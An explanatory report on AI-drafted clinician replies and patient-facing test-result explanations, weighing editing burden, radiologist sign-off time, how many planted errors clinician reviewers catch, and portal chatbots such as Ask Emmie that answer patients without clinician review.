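A Dartmouth study drew attention in July 2026 with the claim that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much text clinicians would have to change. It did not measure time or test the drafts on live messages.

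The study used most of a set of 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and their clinicians to train models. For the tests, LLMs drafted replies to several hundred messages that a clinician had also answered. A program split each clinician's reply into sentences and tried to match each one to text in the draft. Sentences without a match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and anything left over in the draft counted as text to delete.

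Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the best result, with a prompt that described what clinicians usually put in their replies. On average, a clinician would have kept only 20% of its draft, and that text would have made up 43% of the reply she wanted. Seegmiller and colleagues combine such figures into a single score, here 26%, which they interpret as the share of editing that the draft would save. Burdick, one of the co-authors, thinks that a clinician who has to change 75% of a draft may do better to start over. He guesses that drafts help substantially only when clinicians change less than 30% of the text.

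The method probably exaggerates the amount of editing. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 24%, no better than Gemini's, although most of the clinicians' text was presumably medically sound. Doctors write different things, and a busy doctor may send a sound draft that he would never have written. In the Dutch study, physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept 86% of it on average. That figure is too favorable because it leaves out the drafts they rejected, but it shows how far real editing can differ from the estimate.

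The Dartmouth findings also apply only partly to test results. The models' main weakness was that their replies rarely included questions. Without special prompts or training, 2% of replies from three small models included a question about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. The same models gave a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Giving an assessment without asking questions is a fault when a patient reports unexplained nausea, but a patient waiting for a comment on a test result expects an assessment.

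However, assessments may be the slowest part to correct. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians changed AI-written messages. Edits about clinical interpretation took the most time each, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A result comment is mostly clinical interpretation. Changing "harmless" to "indeterminate" takes a second, but the doctor first has to decide whether "harmless" is wrong for this patient.

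### Comments that nobody would have written

Without the tool, clinicians would write nothing about many test results, although all of these comparisons assume they would write something. One clinician in the Stanford pilot praised the drafts for covering all the results, "which I often used to skip." In the survey, 42% of respondents said the tool motivated them to send comments more often. Each additional comment takes time the clinician did not spend before, even if they approve it quickly.

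Suppose a doctor receives 100 results and comments on 30 of them, spending 90 seconds on each comment. The table shows the doctor's total time if drafts save a minute per comment, which is close to the Stanford estimate, or nine seconds, as at Memorial Hermann. The other numbers are invented.

| Situation | Comments sent | Time per comment | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts | 30 | 90 seconds | 45 minutes |
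| Drafts save one minute | 30 | 30 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Drafts save one minute, every patient gets a comment | 100 | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Drafts save nine seconds | 30 | 81 seconds | 40.5 minutes |
| Drafts save nine seconds, every patient gets a comment | 100 | 81 seconds | 135 minutes |

If drafts save a minute per comment, the doctor can send three times as many comments before he spends more time on them than he used to. If they save nine seconds, his total time exceeds what it used to be at the 34th comment. Two doctors could have the same average saving per comment, which is the figure hospitals publish, even if one now gets home earlier and the other later.

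In return for the extra time, 70 more patients receive an explanation that a doctor has checked, and some of them might otherwise have called or sent a message. But a hospital should count this as a new service and compare the time it takes with the time needed for other ways of helping patients understand their results.

Drafts can also take up clinicians' time when nobody sends them. In the New York study, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that clinicians never answered. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes the resulting clutter and suggests that future systems draft only where a draft is likely to help. For test results, letting doctors request drafts would spare them the unwanted ones, but patients whose results they used to skip might still hear nothing.

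Clinicians at Stanford could ignore the draft, and Memorial Hermann's figures cover only comments that clinicians chose to start from a draft. Clinicians lose that choice if a hospital promises every patient an explanation and requires the ordering clinician to approve each one. They must then also deal with the long, awkward or badly drafted explanations that clinicians in the pilots could discard without sending anything. Reviewing 40,000 explanations a year would take about 330 hours at 30 seconds each, or 900 hours at 81 seconds each.

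## Sign-off by the radiologist and the reading time it adds

Radiologists rarely write to patients, so checking an explanation is new work for them. After signing a report, the radiologist has to read a second text about the same scan before opening the next one. An ordering clinician who approves a draft at least saves some typing if he would have sent the patient a comment on the result anyway.

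According to *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, radiologists began to think of patients as readers only in the late 20th century. *Generating colloquial radiology reports with large language models* describes writing a second version by hand as a significant burden. In Health Imaging's *Large language models make radiology reports more patient friendly*, two South Korean researchers say it would be difficult to assign radiologists this task under the current medical system. When a model writes the explanation, the radiologist checks it instead, so a hospital needs to know how long checking takes and whether a radiologist is the right person to do it.

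### Knowing the scan but not the patient

The argument for sign-off by the radiologist who wrote the report is that she knows what she meant. Radiologists hedge a lot, and the same phrase can express a serious suspicion in one report and routine caution in another. If a report ends with "cannot exclude malignancy", the ordering clinician may have to guess which is meant, and the model has even less information. The radiologist can tell at once whether the explanation makes the phrase sound too worrying or not worrying enough.

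The radiologist also cares about the wording. Morris Panner of Intelerad told Hardner that radiologists describe their "product" as the diagnosis that goes out under their name. If she also signs the explanation, she becomes responsible for it. She is often the only clinician who has read the report when the patient opens it. Hardner cites research in which patients saw 44% of radiology reports before the ordering doctor did.

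However, the radiologist may know little about the patient beyond the request form. She may not know whether anyone has told a cancer patient about his tumor. If no one has, she could approve an accurate explanation that mentions the tumor in passing, and he would learn of his cancer that way.

The radiologist is well placed to judge whether the explanation matches the report, but has little basis for judging whether it suits the person who will read it. If the model adds a sentence about treatment, she often can't correct it because she doesn't know what the ordering clinician is planning, so it makes sense for her to delete it.

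### Emory's 25 words

Radiologists mostly deleted text when they edited AI-written explanations in a study by Hanzhou Li and colleagues at Emory University in Atlanta, published in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. According to RT Medical, a radiology software company, the researchers enrolled 100 outpatients in summer 2025, before their scheduled scans. Each patient later received a login to a web application with an explanation that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written and a radiologist had edited. Patients could click on medical terms for more information or watch a video generated from the edited text. Those who completed a questionnaire received a $15 gift card.

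Patients' median rating of their own comprehension rose from 4 out of 5 before the study to 5 afterward, and 48% named the explanations as the most helpful feature. Because the median started at 4, it could rise by at most one point.

On average, the radiologists cut 24.75 words from each explanation and added 0.13. RT Medical describes the cuts as excess language and potential hallucinations. Deleting that many words takes a few seconds, but the radiologist has to read the whole explanation to decide what to cut. RT Medical doesn't report how long the reading and editing took.

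The additions are harder to interpret. If the average covers 100 explanations, the radiologists added about 13 words in total. Repairing an omission requires adding words, so either GPT-5 left out almost nothing important or the radiologists were mainly looking for things to cut. The second possibility is worrying because a radiologist who reads only the explanation will see any unsupported sentence in it, but won't see what it left out of the source report.

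Patients had mixed feelings about doing without the radiologist's edits. Asked whether they would be comfortable with explanations that no physician had edited, 28% said somewhat comfortable and 26% very comfortable. Li and colleagues read the answers as a sign of reservations about unsupervised AI, but they could also mean that a slight majority, 54%, had no strong objection to it. A radiologist had edited every explanation the patients read, so they had never seen an unedited one, and some may have credited GPT-5 for her cuts.

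### What radiologists corrected in Munich

Radiologists at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) found more serious mistakes. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification of Oncologic CT* (2025), Philipp Prucker, Felix Busch and colleagues enrolled 200 adults with cancer who had routine follow-up CT scans in April and May 2025. They assigned patients alternately to the standard report or to an explanation by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that ran on the hospital's own computers. A radiologist had to review every explanation. The table gives the share of explanations with each kind of error.

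| Error | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Omission | 2% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Inappropriate addition | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The explanations went to 100 patients, so each percentage point presumably represents one patient. Between four and eight explanations therefore had a severe factual error or omission, depending on how many had both. That is far above the 0.9% rate of clinically significant errors reported by Alabed and colleagues. The radiology reports may account for part of the difference, since a follow-up report on a cancer patient can list many lesions, each with a size and a comparison with the last scan. The Munich team also used a model small enough for a hospital to run itself, and may have defined severe errors more broadly.

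The omissions make Emory's 13 added words look even odder. If 7% of the Emory explanations had left something out, and each fix had added ten words, the average addition would have been 0.7 words, about five times the reported figure. GPT-5 is a stronger model than Llama 3.3, and many outpatient scans are simpler than cancer scans, so the gap could be real. It would still be worth rereading the Emory explanations for omissions alone.

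Reviewers corrected the Munich explanations before patients saw them, according to TUM's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025). The trial therefore measured the combined benefit of the model and the radiologist's review. Patients took a median of two minutes to read the explanation, compared with seven for the standard report, and 80% found it easy to understand, compared with 9% for the standard report. Patients knew which version they had and rated their own comprehension, which may have inflated the ratings for the explanations, but the differences are very large. Prucker thinks hospitals still need the review because, without it, patients may in the worst case receive incorrect information about their illness.

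How much a reviewer has to change also depends on what she counts as an error. In an example TUM published, the radiologist had noted a small pericardial effusion, which is fluid around the heart. The AI-written explanation mentioned the fluid, added "This is a common finding" and left it to the doctor to decide whether it mattered. The quoted part of the source report doesn't call the finding common. Madden Yee's *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports* reproduces a figure from the paper that appears to show the same case, and the caption describes the text as free of errors. Paschali and colleagues counted any new description as a hallucination, so they would probably have disagreed. A radiologist who applied their standard would spend much longer editing.

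### Vermont's edits and delays

Reviewers in an earlier trial applied a similar standard. Berigan, Short and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Model-Generated Radiology Report Summaries on Patient Comprehension*, randomly assigned 99 patients to four groups. All could read the standard report in the patient portal. One group received nothing else, one also received an explanation by Google's Gemini, one also received a patient-friendly report from a product called Scanslated, and one received both additions.

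Reviewers checked the 51 Gemini explanations and edited 41 (80%) before release. They usually did so to remove suggestions about prognosis, treatment or causes, according to AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*. A radiologist without the patient's history can say least about these subjects.

The trial appeared in 2024 and used an early version of Gemini, so its editing rate may not hold for current models. Compared with patients who received only the standard report, those who also received the Scanslated report had about three times the odds of reporting better understanding, and those who received both the Scanslated report and the Gemini explanation had about five times. AuntMinnie mentions no such gain for the Gemini explanation alone, but with about 25 patients in each group, the researchers could easily have missed one.

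Later reviewers seem to have edited less. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* describes two studies, one in oncology clinics and one among Dutch outpatients, in which explanations typically needed only minor edits. Better models are one likely reason. Another is that hospitals set different thresholds for what a reviewer must fix. According to the same review, these thresholds are a major influence on whether sign-off is feasible.

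The waiting time in Vermont is more troubling than the editing rate. Patients received the simplified reports after median delays of 2.94 to 4.21 days, and the review lists the editing as a contributing factor. Editing a few paragraphs doesn't take three days, so the text was presumably sitting in a queue for most of that time. By the time it arrived, many patients would have read the standard report, looked up the frightening words and perhaps phoned the hospital.

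Delaying the review also makes it take longer. Just after signing, the radiologist knows the report and needs to read only the explanation, but three days and several hundred scans later, she has to read both. RT Medical argues that the explanation should come from the same software she writes the report in, rather than from a separate app. The company sells radiology software, so it has an interest in saying this, but it is probably right.

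### Two hours for a hundred reports

A Chinese study of a related task allows a rough estimate of the reading time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, gave three radiologists 300 reports and timed them as they looked for errors. The radiologists had three to ten years of experience and worked without the images. Their average times ranged from 29 to 37 seconds for an X-ray report, 64 to 81 seconds for a CT report and 75 to 85 seconds for an MRI report. The most experienced radiologist was the fastest on all three types.

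Wang and colleagues also write that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average. The table applies their timings to a day of 100 reports. The first row roughly follows the mix of scans at the Kunming hospital that supplied most of their data, and the second uses an invented mix.

| Day's list | X-ray | CT | MRI | At the fastest reader's pace | At the slowest reader's pace |
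|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunming mix | 11 | 70 | 19 | 1 hour 43 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| Mostly X-rays | 60 | 25 | 15 | 1 hour 14 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes |

With the Kunming mix, checking explanations would take a radiologist about two hours of an eight-hour day. Senior radiologists in these hospitals review reports drafted by junior colleagues, so they get through more scans than someone who reads each one from scratch. A radiologist who reads 30 CT scans herself in a day would need 32 to 41 minutes to check the explanations.

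These timings are only a proxy, because Wang and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare an explanation with its source report. That comparison could take less time. The radiologists in the study were reading other people's reports for the first time, every report contained at least one error, and they had to sort each error into one of five categories. A radiologist who has just signed the report skips most of that and might approve a short, correct explanation in 20 seconds.

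The added time could also be higher. Wang's three radiologists looked for mistakes and contradictions within a single text, whereas checking an explanation properly means going back and forth between two. Their timings also exclude editing. If a radiologist edited 80 of 100 explanations, roughly the share edited by the reviewers in Vermont, and each edit took 20 seconds, editing would add about 27 minutes. Wang's radiologists also missed or misclassified many errors at this pace, so a more thorough check would presumably take longer.

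A hospital could measure the added reading time directly by having its radiology software record when the explanation opens and when the radiologist approves it. A month of these records would be more useful than any proxy. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* lists time, workflow and cost among the remaining research gaps, and Berigan's team wanted future work to examine the return on investment.

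Most of the benefit goes to the patient, who understands her result, and to the ordering clinician, who may get fewer questions about it, but the radiology department supplies the two hours. If nobody pays for that time or takes other work off the radiologist's list, the radiologist will have to read scans faster, approve explanations faster or go home later. Reading scans faster would be worse for patients, because a correct diagnosis matters more to them than a readable explanation.

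Some radiologists think much of this reading is unnecessary. The Radiology Business article *'RadGPT' system improves radiology report readability and is ready for 'immediate' use* describes a Stanford system that explains the concepts in a report and answers questions about them. One radiologist and four residents gave half of its output the highest possible score, and they found no answer that a patient could misconstrue in a way that would affect safety or care. The team suggested the system was ready for immediate use in health records.

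Five raters from the field can't rule out rare errors, but only some of the text needs a new check for each patient. The definition of a nodule stays the same, so a radiologist could approve it once and the hospital could reuse it thousands of times, while a sentence about a particular patient's 6 mm nodule has to be checked individually. If hospitals moved the definitions into fixed, clickable text, as the Emory team did with medical terms, the radiologist would have a shorter explanation to read for each patient.

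### What the American College of Radiology tells patients

The American College of Radiology, the professional society for radiologists in the United States, has a patient handout called *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*. It describes how an AI such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude rewrites the final report in non-medical terms. It doesn't mention whether anyone checks the explanation before the patient receives it, so a department could use the same handout under sign-off or direct release.

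The College does warn patients that the text may contain a mistake and that the AI may not "understand" why their provider ordered the test. It says the provider and the radiologist are the best people to discuss the results with, and advises patients to talk to either one if they find something unclear, confusing or worrisome. That is reasonable advice for a patient who reads that she has a tumor, but it does little for one whose explanation has left out the repeat scan, because nothing in the text would confuse or worry her.

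The handout also says that AI does not provide new medical opinions in these summaries. In Vermont, most of the reviewers' edits removed suggestions about prognosis, treatment and causes, which are medical opinions. Today's models may add fewer of them, but a department that tells patients this should check whether it is true of its own explanations.

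## How many errors clinician review catches

Sign-off protects patients only if clinicians notice the mistakes in the explanations they review. The trials in Munich and Vermont can't show how often that happens, because they counted only the errors that reviewers found. To measure the share caught, researchers have to plant errors in drafts and check which ones remain when the clinician sends the explanation.

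### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

Biro and colleagues published such a test in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medication, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

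In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-written drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Five noticed the error in the draft about a sick child. Afterward, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

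Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of them must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Perhaps they softened the tone or added a sentence about an appointment. A hospital that assumed every edited draft had been properly checked would have counted these reviews as successes.

The study is small, and a different set of four errors might have produced a very different result. The physicians also knew that no real patient would read their replies, so they may have been less careful than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, which gave the physicians far more reason to stay alert than they would have with a tool that makes a serious mistake in one of every hundred explanations.

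A physician also had to think about the patient's symptoms to see what was wrong with the blood clot draft. Errors in an explanation of test results should be easier to find, provided that the reviewer compares the explanation with the source report.

There seems to be no published experiment that plants errors in explanations of test results and counts how many clinicians catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collected the published figures they could find on how well people detect omissions, and none concerns explanations of test results. In a similar planned study, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, physicians will log the errors they notice in AI-written discharge documents for patients, but the protocol does not count the errors they miss. For now, the one-third figure from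 Biro's study is a stand-in for a direct measurement.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product and could ignore. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

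The effect may depend little on whether the advice comes from an AI. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate regardless of the label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). One likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to judge new information against what one read first. If the doctor of the woman with the nodule reads "a small, harmless spot" before he opens the CT report, he may treat the radiologist's "indeterminate" as a formality. Fluent, confident prose could well make this worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

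People also defer more when checking is difficult, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* points out. An electrocardiogram is fairly easy to check, because the clinician can look at the tracing beside the computer's reading. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. That share is much lower than in Biro's simulation, but a tenth of the patients still received unnecessary drugs.

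Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a "vigilance decrement", in which people pay less attention to a system because it is nearly always right. Suppose a doctor approves 20 explanations a day and 1% contain a serious error, or about one a week. If he catches a third of them, he will notice one about every three weeks, after reading some 300 explanations. AHRQ adds that automation bias is more likely under time pressure or a high workload, and most clinicians work through their inboxes under such conditions.

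Omissions are also hard to catch because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. If the explanation leaves out the repeat scan, the doctor will notice only by checking it against each point in the CT report. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians looked for missing content by comparing AI-written summaries with doctor-patient conversations and hospital records. Working without help, they highlighted only 50.4% of what GPT-5 had defined as important omissions and took more than 11 minutes per review. Doctors should catch a larger share with a CT report, which is much shorter, but few would spend even two minutes checking.

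It isn't certain that omissions are harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's study caught both kinds at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third. But the omissions in that study included a failure to recognize an emergency, which a doctor can spot from medical knowledge alone. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commenting on AI-written summaries of patient records reported missing information more often than hallucinations. Physicians can evidently notice gaps, though the study doesn't show how many they overlooked.

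Automation bias also seems weaker in some real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. Their notes were indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't receive one, so they didn't appear to be copying the assessment. However, they were writing their own notes, while a doctor approving an explanation starts with the AI's text and needs a reason to change it.

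### When reviewers know there are errors

Radiologists catch far more errors when asked to look for them. Gertz and colleagues took 200 radiology reports and planted 150 errors in half of them, including omissions and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists found an average of 134 errors (89.3%), and attending radiologists and residents found 120 (80.0%), according to Health Tech World's *GPT-4 matches radiologists in detecting errors in radiology reports*. The fastest reader took 25.1 seconds per report, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

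*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* reports that senior and attending radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8% of errors. The journal version, Shen (2026), also gives results for two residents, who found only 25% and 50% of the critical omissions. A hospital that left sign-off to its most junior doctors might therefore lose much of the benefit of review.

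These results can't be compared directly with Biro's, because a spelling mistake or a left-right mix-up is easier to find than a missed blood clot. But the instruction to look for errors probably explains much of the difference. Gertz's radiologists had no other task, and half of the reports they checked contained errors, whereas a doctor approving explanations after clinic mainly wants to finish.

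### The argument against relying on vigilance

In a 2024 *JAMA* commentary, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter concluded from this kind of evidence that a hospital can't make AI safe by relying on clinicians to stay watchful, because people are prone to err, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024). They recommend designing AI tools so that human vigilance works better, which puts the burden on whoever builds and buys the tool. They don't propose removing the clinician.

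In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. His example is an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious when the endocrinologist thinks it is a benign cyst. If she overrides the tool, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and risk being blamed later. The example fits explanations poorly, since a doctor who disagrees with a sentence can delete it in seconds without having to justify it. But the broader point applies, because the doctor is still expected to check the AI's output while looking after patients. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins, writing with two co-authors about assistive AI generally, called this burden "almost superhuman", according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

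*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers fail on different cases. A radiologist who didn't notice that her own report named the wrong side of the body may miss the same error in the explanation. By contrast, review should work well when a model misreads an unusual abbreviation that any doctor in the department would understand.

Catching a third of the errors is better than catching none if everything else stays the same. But if a hospital accepts a worse model because a doctor will check its output, the benefit can disappear. When review catches a third of errors, a model with a 1.5% error rate leaves patients with as many wrong explanations as an unreviewed model with a 1% error rate.

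### Ways to catch more

There is little evidence that training helps clinicians catch more errors. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial of medical students in which cognitive forcing, a technique for making doctors stop and question their first impression, did not reduce diagnostic errors. Training might work better if it showed each doctor the planted errors they had missed, though this is a guess.

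More evidence supports highlighting the relevant parts of the source report. Bedi and colleagues built software that marks source sentences the summary has probably left out, and summary sentences the source probably doesn't support. In their study of 75 reviews, clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves when they had these marks and 50.4% when they didn't. That difference could be due to chance. Together, the clinicians and the software marked 79.0% of the omissions, and reviews took no longer with the software than without it.

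That 79% describes what the software showed the clinicians, who did not necessarily act on it. According to an automated check, their edits removed similar shares of omissions with and without the marks. Clinicians also edited unsupported sentences about equally often whether or not the software had flagged them. The method looks more practical for short documents. On chest X-ray reports, the software marked about two of every eight sentences, and these included 90% of the omissions. However, it was checking draft conclusions for doctors, not explanations for patients.

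Highlighting could also make reviewers less careful about whatever isn't highlighted. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians made treatment decisions with wrong AI predictions, with those predictions withheld, or with no AI at all. Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its level without AI, but clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The increase in undertreatment appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice before.

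Forced comparison would make the reviewer go through the source report point by point. For the nodule, the doctor might have to answer on screen whether the explanation gives the size, the side, the radiologist's uncertainty and the repeat scan before he could approve it. No trial of this with clinicians has turned up, and a clinician could answer every question without checking the report. Fox and colleagues did find that it helps software. When they asked models whether consultation notes were complete, none of eight standard designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones. When the software first listed the facts and then looked for each one, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. This was an improvement, but it still missed about three quarters of the notes with omissions. Fox works for Composo, a company that uses such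 checks in its business.

Some hospitals may prefer to monitor how often clinicians edit explanations. This is easy because the software already has both the draft and the final version, but the edit rate is hard to interpret. A doctor who never edits may have an excellent model or may have stopped reading, and an edited draft can still contain the error, as in Biro's study. Monitoring could identify a doctor who approves long explanations in three seconds, which is too fast to check them.

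A hospital would learn much more by planting known errors in explanations and counting how many its own clinicians catch. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a test inbox, separate from the live record system, where clinicians can try AI message tools without risk to patients. A hospital could use a similar inbox for this test. If clinicians caught about a third of 100 planted errors, the margin of error would be roughly nine percentage points either way. Clinicians who know they are being tested will be more careful than usual, so the hospital would have to treat the result as a best case.

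### What it costs to catch an error

A simple formula gives the number of wrong explanations that reach patients:

Residual errors = N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 explanations and 1% contain an error, close to the rate of clinically significant errors that Alabed and colleagues estimated. Without review, 100 patients receive a wrong explanation. If reviewers catch a third of the errors, about 67 patients still receive one. At 60 seconds per explanation, the reviewers spend about 167 hours, or 5 hours for each error they catch.

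The table keeps the other numbers fixed and varies d.

| Share caught (d) | Basis for the value | Errors caught | Residual errors | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Invented, for a tired reviewer | 10 | 90 | 16.7 |
| 33% | Physicians in Biro's simulation | 33 | 67 | 5.0 |
| 50% | Unaided search for omissions in Bedi and colleagues | 50 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 80% | Attending radiologists and residents in Gertz's study | 80 | 20 | 2.1 |

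The checking time per serious error caught equals the time to check one explanation divided by the product of the error rate and the share of errors reviewers catch. It therefore doesn't depend on how many explanations the hospital produces, but it rises sharply as the model improves. If a better model made serious errors in only 0.1% of explanations, reviewers who still caught a third of them would spend 50 hours per error caught. They would probably catch less than a third, because they would almost never see a mistake. A hospital could reduce the time per error caught if it could identify the explanations most likely to contain serious errors and review only those.

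A short review time per error caught can also be misleading. If doctors halved their checking time to 30 seconds per explanation and caught a fifth of the errors instead of a third, the time per error caught would fall from 5 hours to about 4.2, but 80 patients would receive a wrong explanation instead of 67.

The error rate depends on what counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used software to look for errors in 565 AI-written consultation notes. The software flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance and 618 survived review by two AI models told to refute them. Those notes are longer than most explanations, but a hospital measuring its own error rate would also have to choose which errors to count. The formula also leaves out any errors that reviewers introduce while editing.

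Some errors do more harm than others, so a hospital can apply the formula to each type of error separately, multiply each result by a weight for harm, and add them up. As an invented example, suppose that 70 of the 100 wrong explanations contain a false alarm, with a weight of 1, and 30 leave out a recommended scan, with a weight of 10.

| Situation | False alarms left | Missing scans left | Total errors left | Weighted harm |
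|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 70 | 30 | 100 | 370 |
| Reviewer reads only the explanation | 40 | 27 | 67 | 310 |
| Reviewer compares it with the source report | 60 | 7 | 67 | 130 |

Both reviewers catch 33 errors, but the first prevents 16% of the weighted harm and the second prevents 65%. The first reviewer notices the word "tumor" because it is alarming, but approves an explanation that never mentions a repeat CT. Review therefore prevents much more harm for the time spent if reviewers go back to the source report.

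Even then, a hospital should consider what else it could do with the time. At an assumed $150 an hour, 5 hours of a doctor's time cost $750, which is a low price for preventing a missed cancer but a high one for preventing a worried phone call. The same 167 hours would pay for 2,000 five-minute calls to patients whose reports recommend another scan, to check that they have booked it. Those calls would also reach patients who received a good explanation but forgot about it.

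## Products that send explanations without a clinician's check

Since March 2026, several American health systems have added patient-portal chatbots that explain test results within seconds. Apparently no clinician reads the answers before patients do, although the companies rarely say so explicitly.

Epic, whose assistant Art drafts result comments for clinicians to check, also makes a chatbot for patients called Ask Emmie, which hospitals usually call Emmie. Epic unveiled it in March, and Sutter Health in California was the first to go live, according to Pennic (2026), in *HIMSS26*. Reid Health, a rural system in Indiana and Ohio, and Community Health Network in Indianapolis have also adopted it. Oracle (2026) announced on August 12 that its portal, which includes a similar chatbot, was generally available in the United States. In Connecticut, Hartford HealthCare and K Health (2026) launched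 PatientGPT in beta on March 26 for a limited number of patients. K Health developed PatientGPT, and Hartford owns a stake in the company.

With all three products, patients get an explanation only if they ask for one. If the woman with the nodule opens her CT report and doesn't understand the word "indeterminate", she can type a question about it. The software gives the language model her question and information from her record, and she can read the answer almost at once.

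| | Ask Emmie at Sutter Health | Oracle's portal | PatientGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records it can use | Whatever the patient can see in Sutter's portal | The patient's record in Oracle's system | The patient's history, medications and visits at Hartford |
| Warning to patients | It can make mistakes, so talk to your provider before making decisions | A bar marks AI-written text, which cites its sources | The terms of service warn of errors and omissions |
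| Urgent problems | It may suggest an appointment | It tells patients to call 911 or go to an emergency room | It can offer a virtual visit, and software can send the chat to a clinician |
| Can clinicians see the chat later? | No | Oracle doesn't say | Yes |

The two announcements and Sutter's information for patients don't list any results that the chatbot won't explain. Emmie has access only to what the patient can see, so if a hospital holds an HIV result until a provider has called the patient, Emmie can't reveal it first. But once a biopsy report showing cancer is in the portal, the patient can ask Emmie about it, even outside office hours.

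### Ask Emmie

Sutter Health's *Emmie*, a question-and-answer page for patients, provides the clearest evidence that nobody checks the AI assistant's answers before patients see them. Sutter tells patients that their provider won't see the chats and that the chats don't become part of the legal medical record. The page never mentions clinician review, so patients have to infer whether anyone checks the answers. Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026) says that the network's patients receive "immediate" responses.

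Emmie can't use records from other organizations, even those that Sutter's portal links to. Suppose the woman had a chest CT at a different hospital two years ago that showed the same 6 mm nodule. That scan would be the best evidence that the nodule isn't growing, but Emmie could not take it into account.

Reid Health's chief information officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, says in an Epic article that Emmie has access to a patient's test results from the last 12 months. If that limit is strict and applies to scans, Emmie could have trouble answering questions about changes in nodules. If a patient had a repeat CT 13 months after the first and asked whether the spot had grown, Emmie would have only the new report. The radiologist would normally mention the earlier scan in that report, but Emmie would have to rely on that one sentence to answer her.

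Hospitals also seem to differ in what they let Emmie do. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* cites an example from Trevor Berceau, a research and development director at Epic, in which a father asks about his son's pink eye and Emmie puts him in the queue for a telehealth visit. Sutter's version can't schedule appointments or message the care team. If the woman mentioned that she had started coughing up blood, it could urge her to get help but couldn't alert her doctor.

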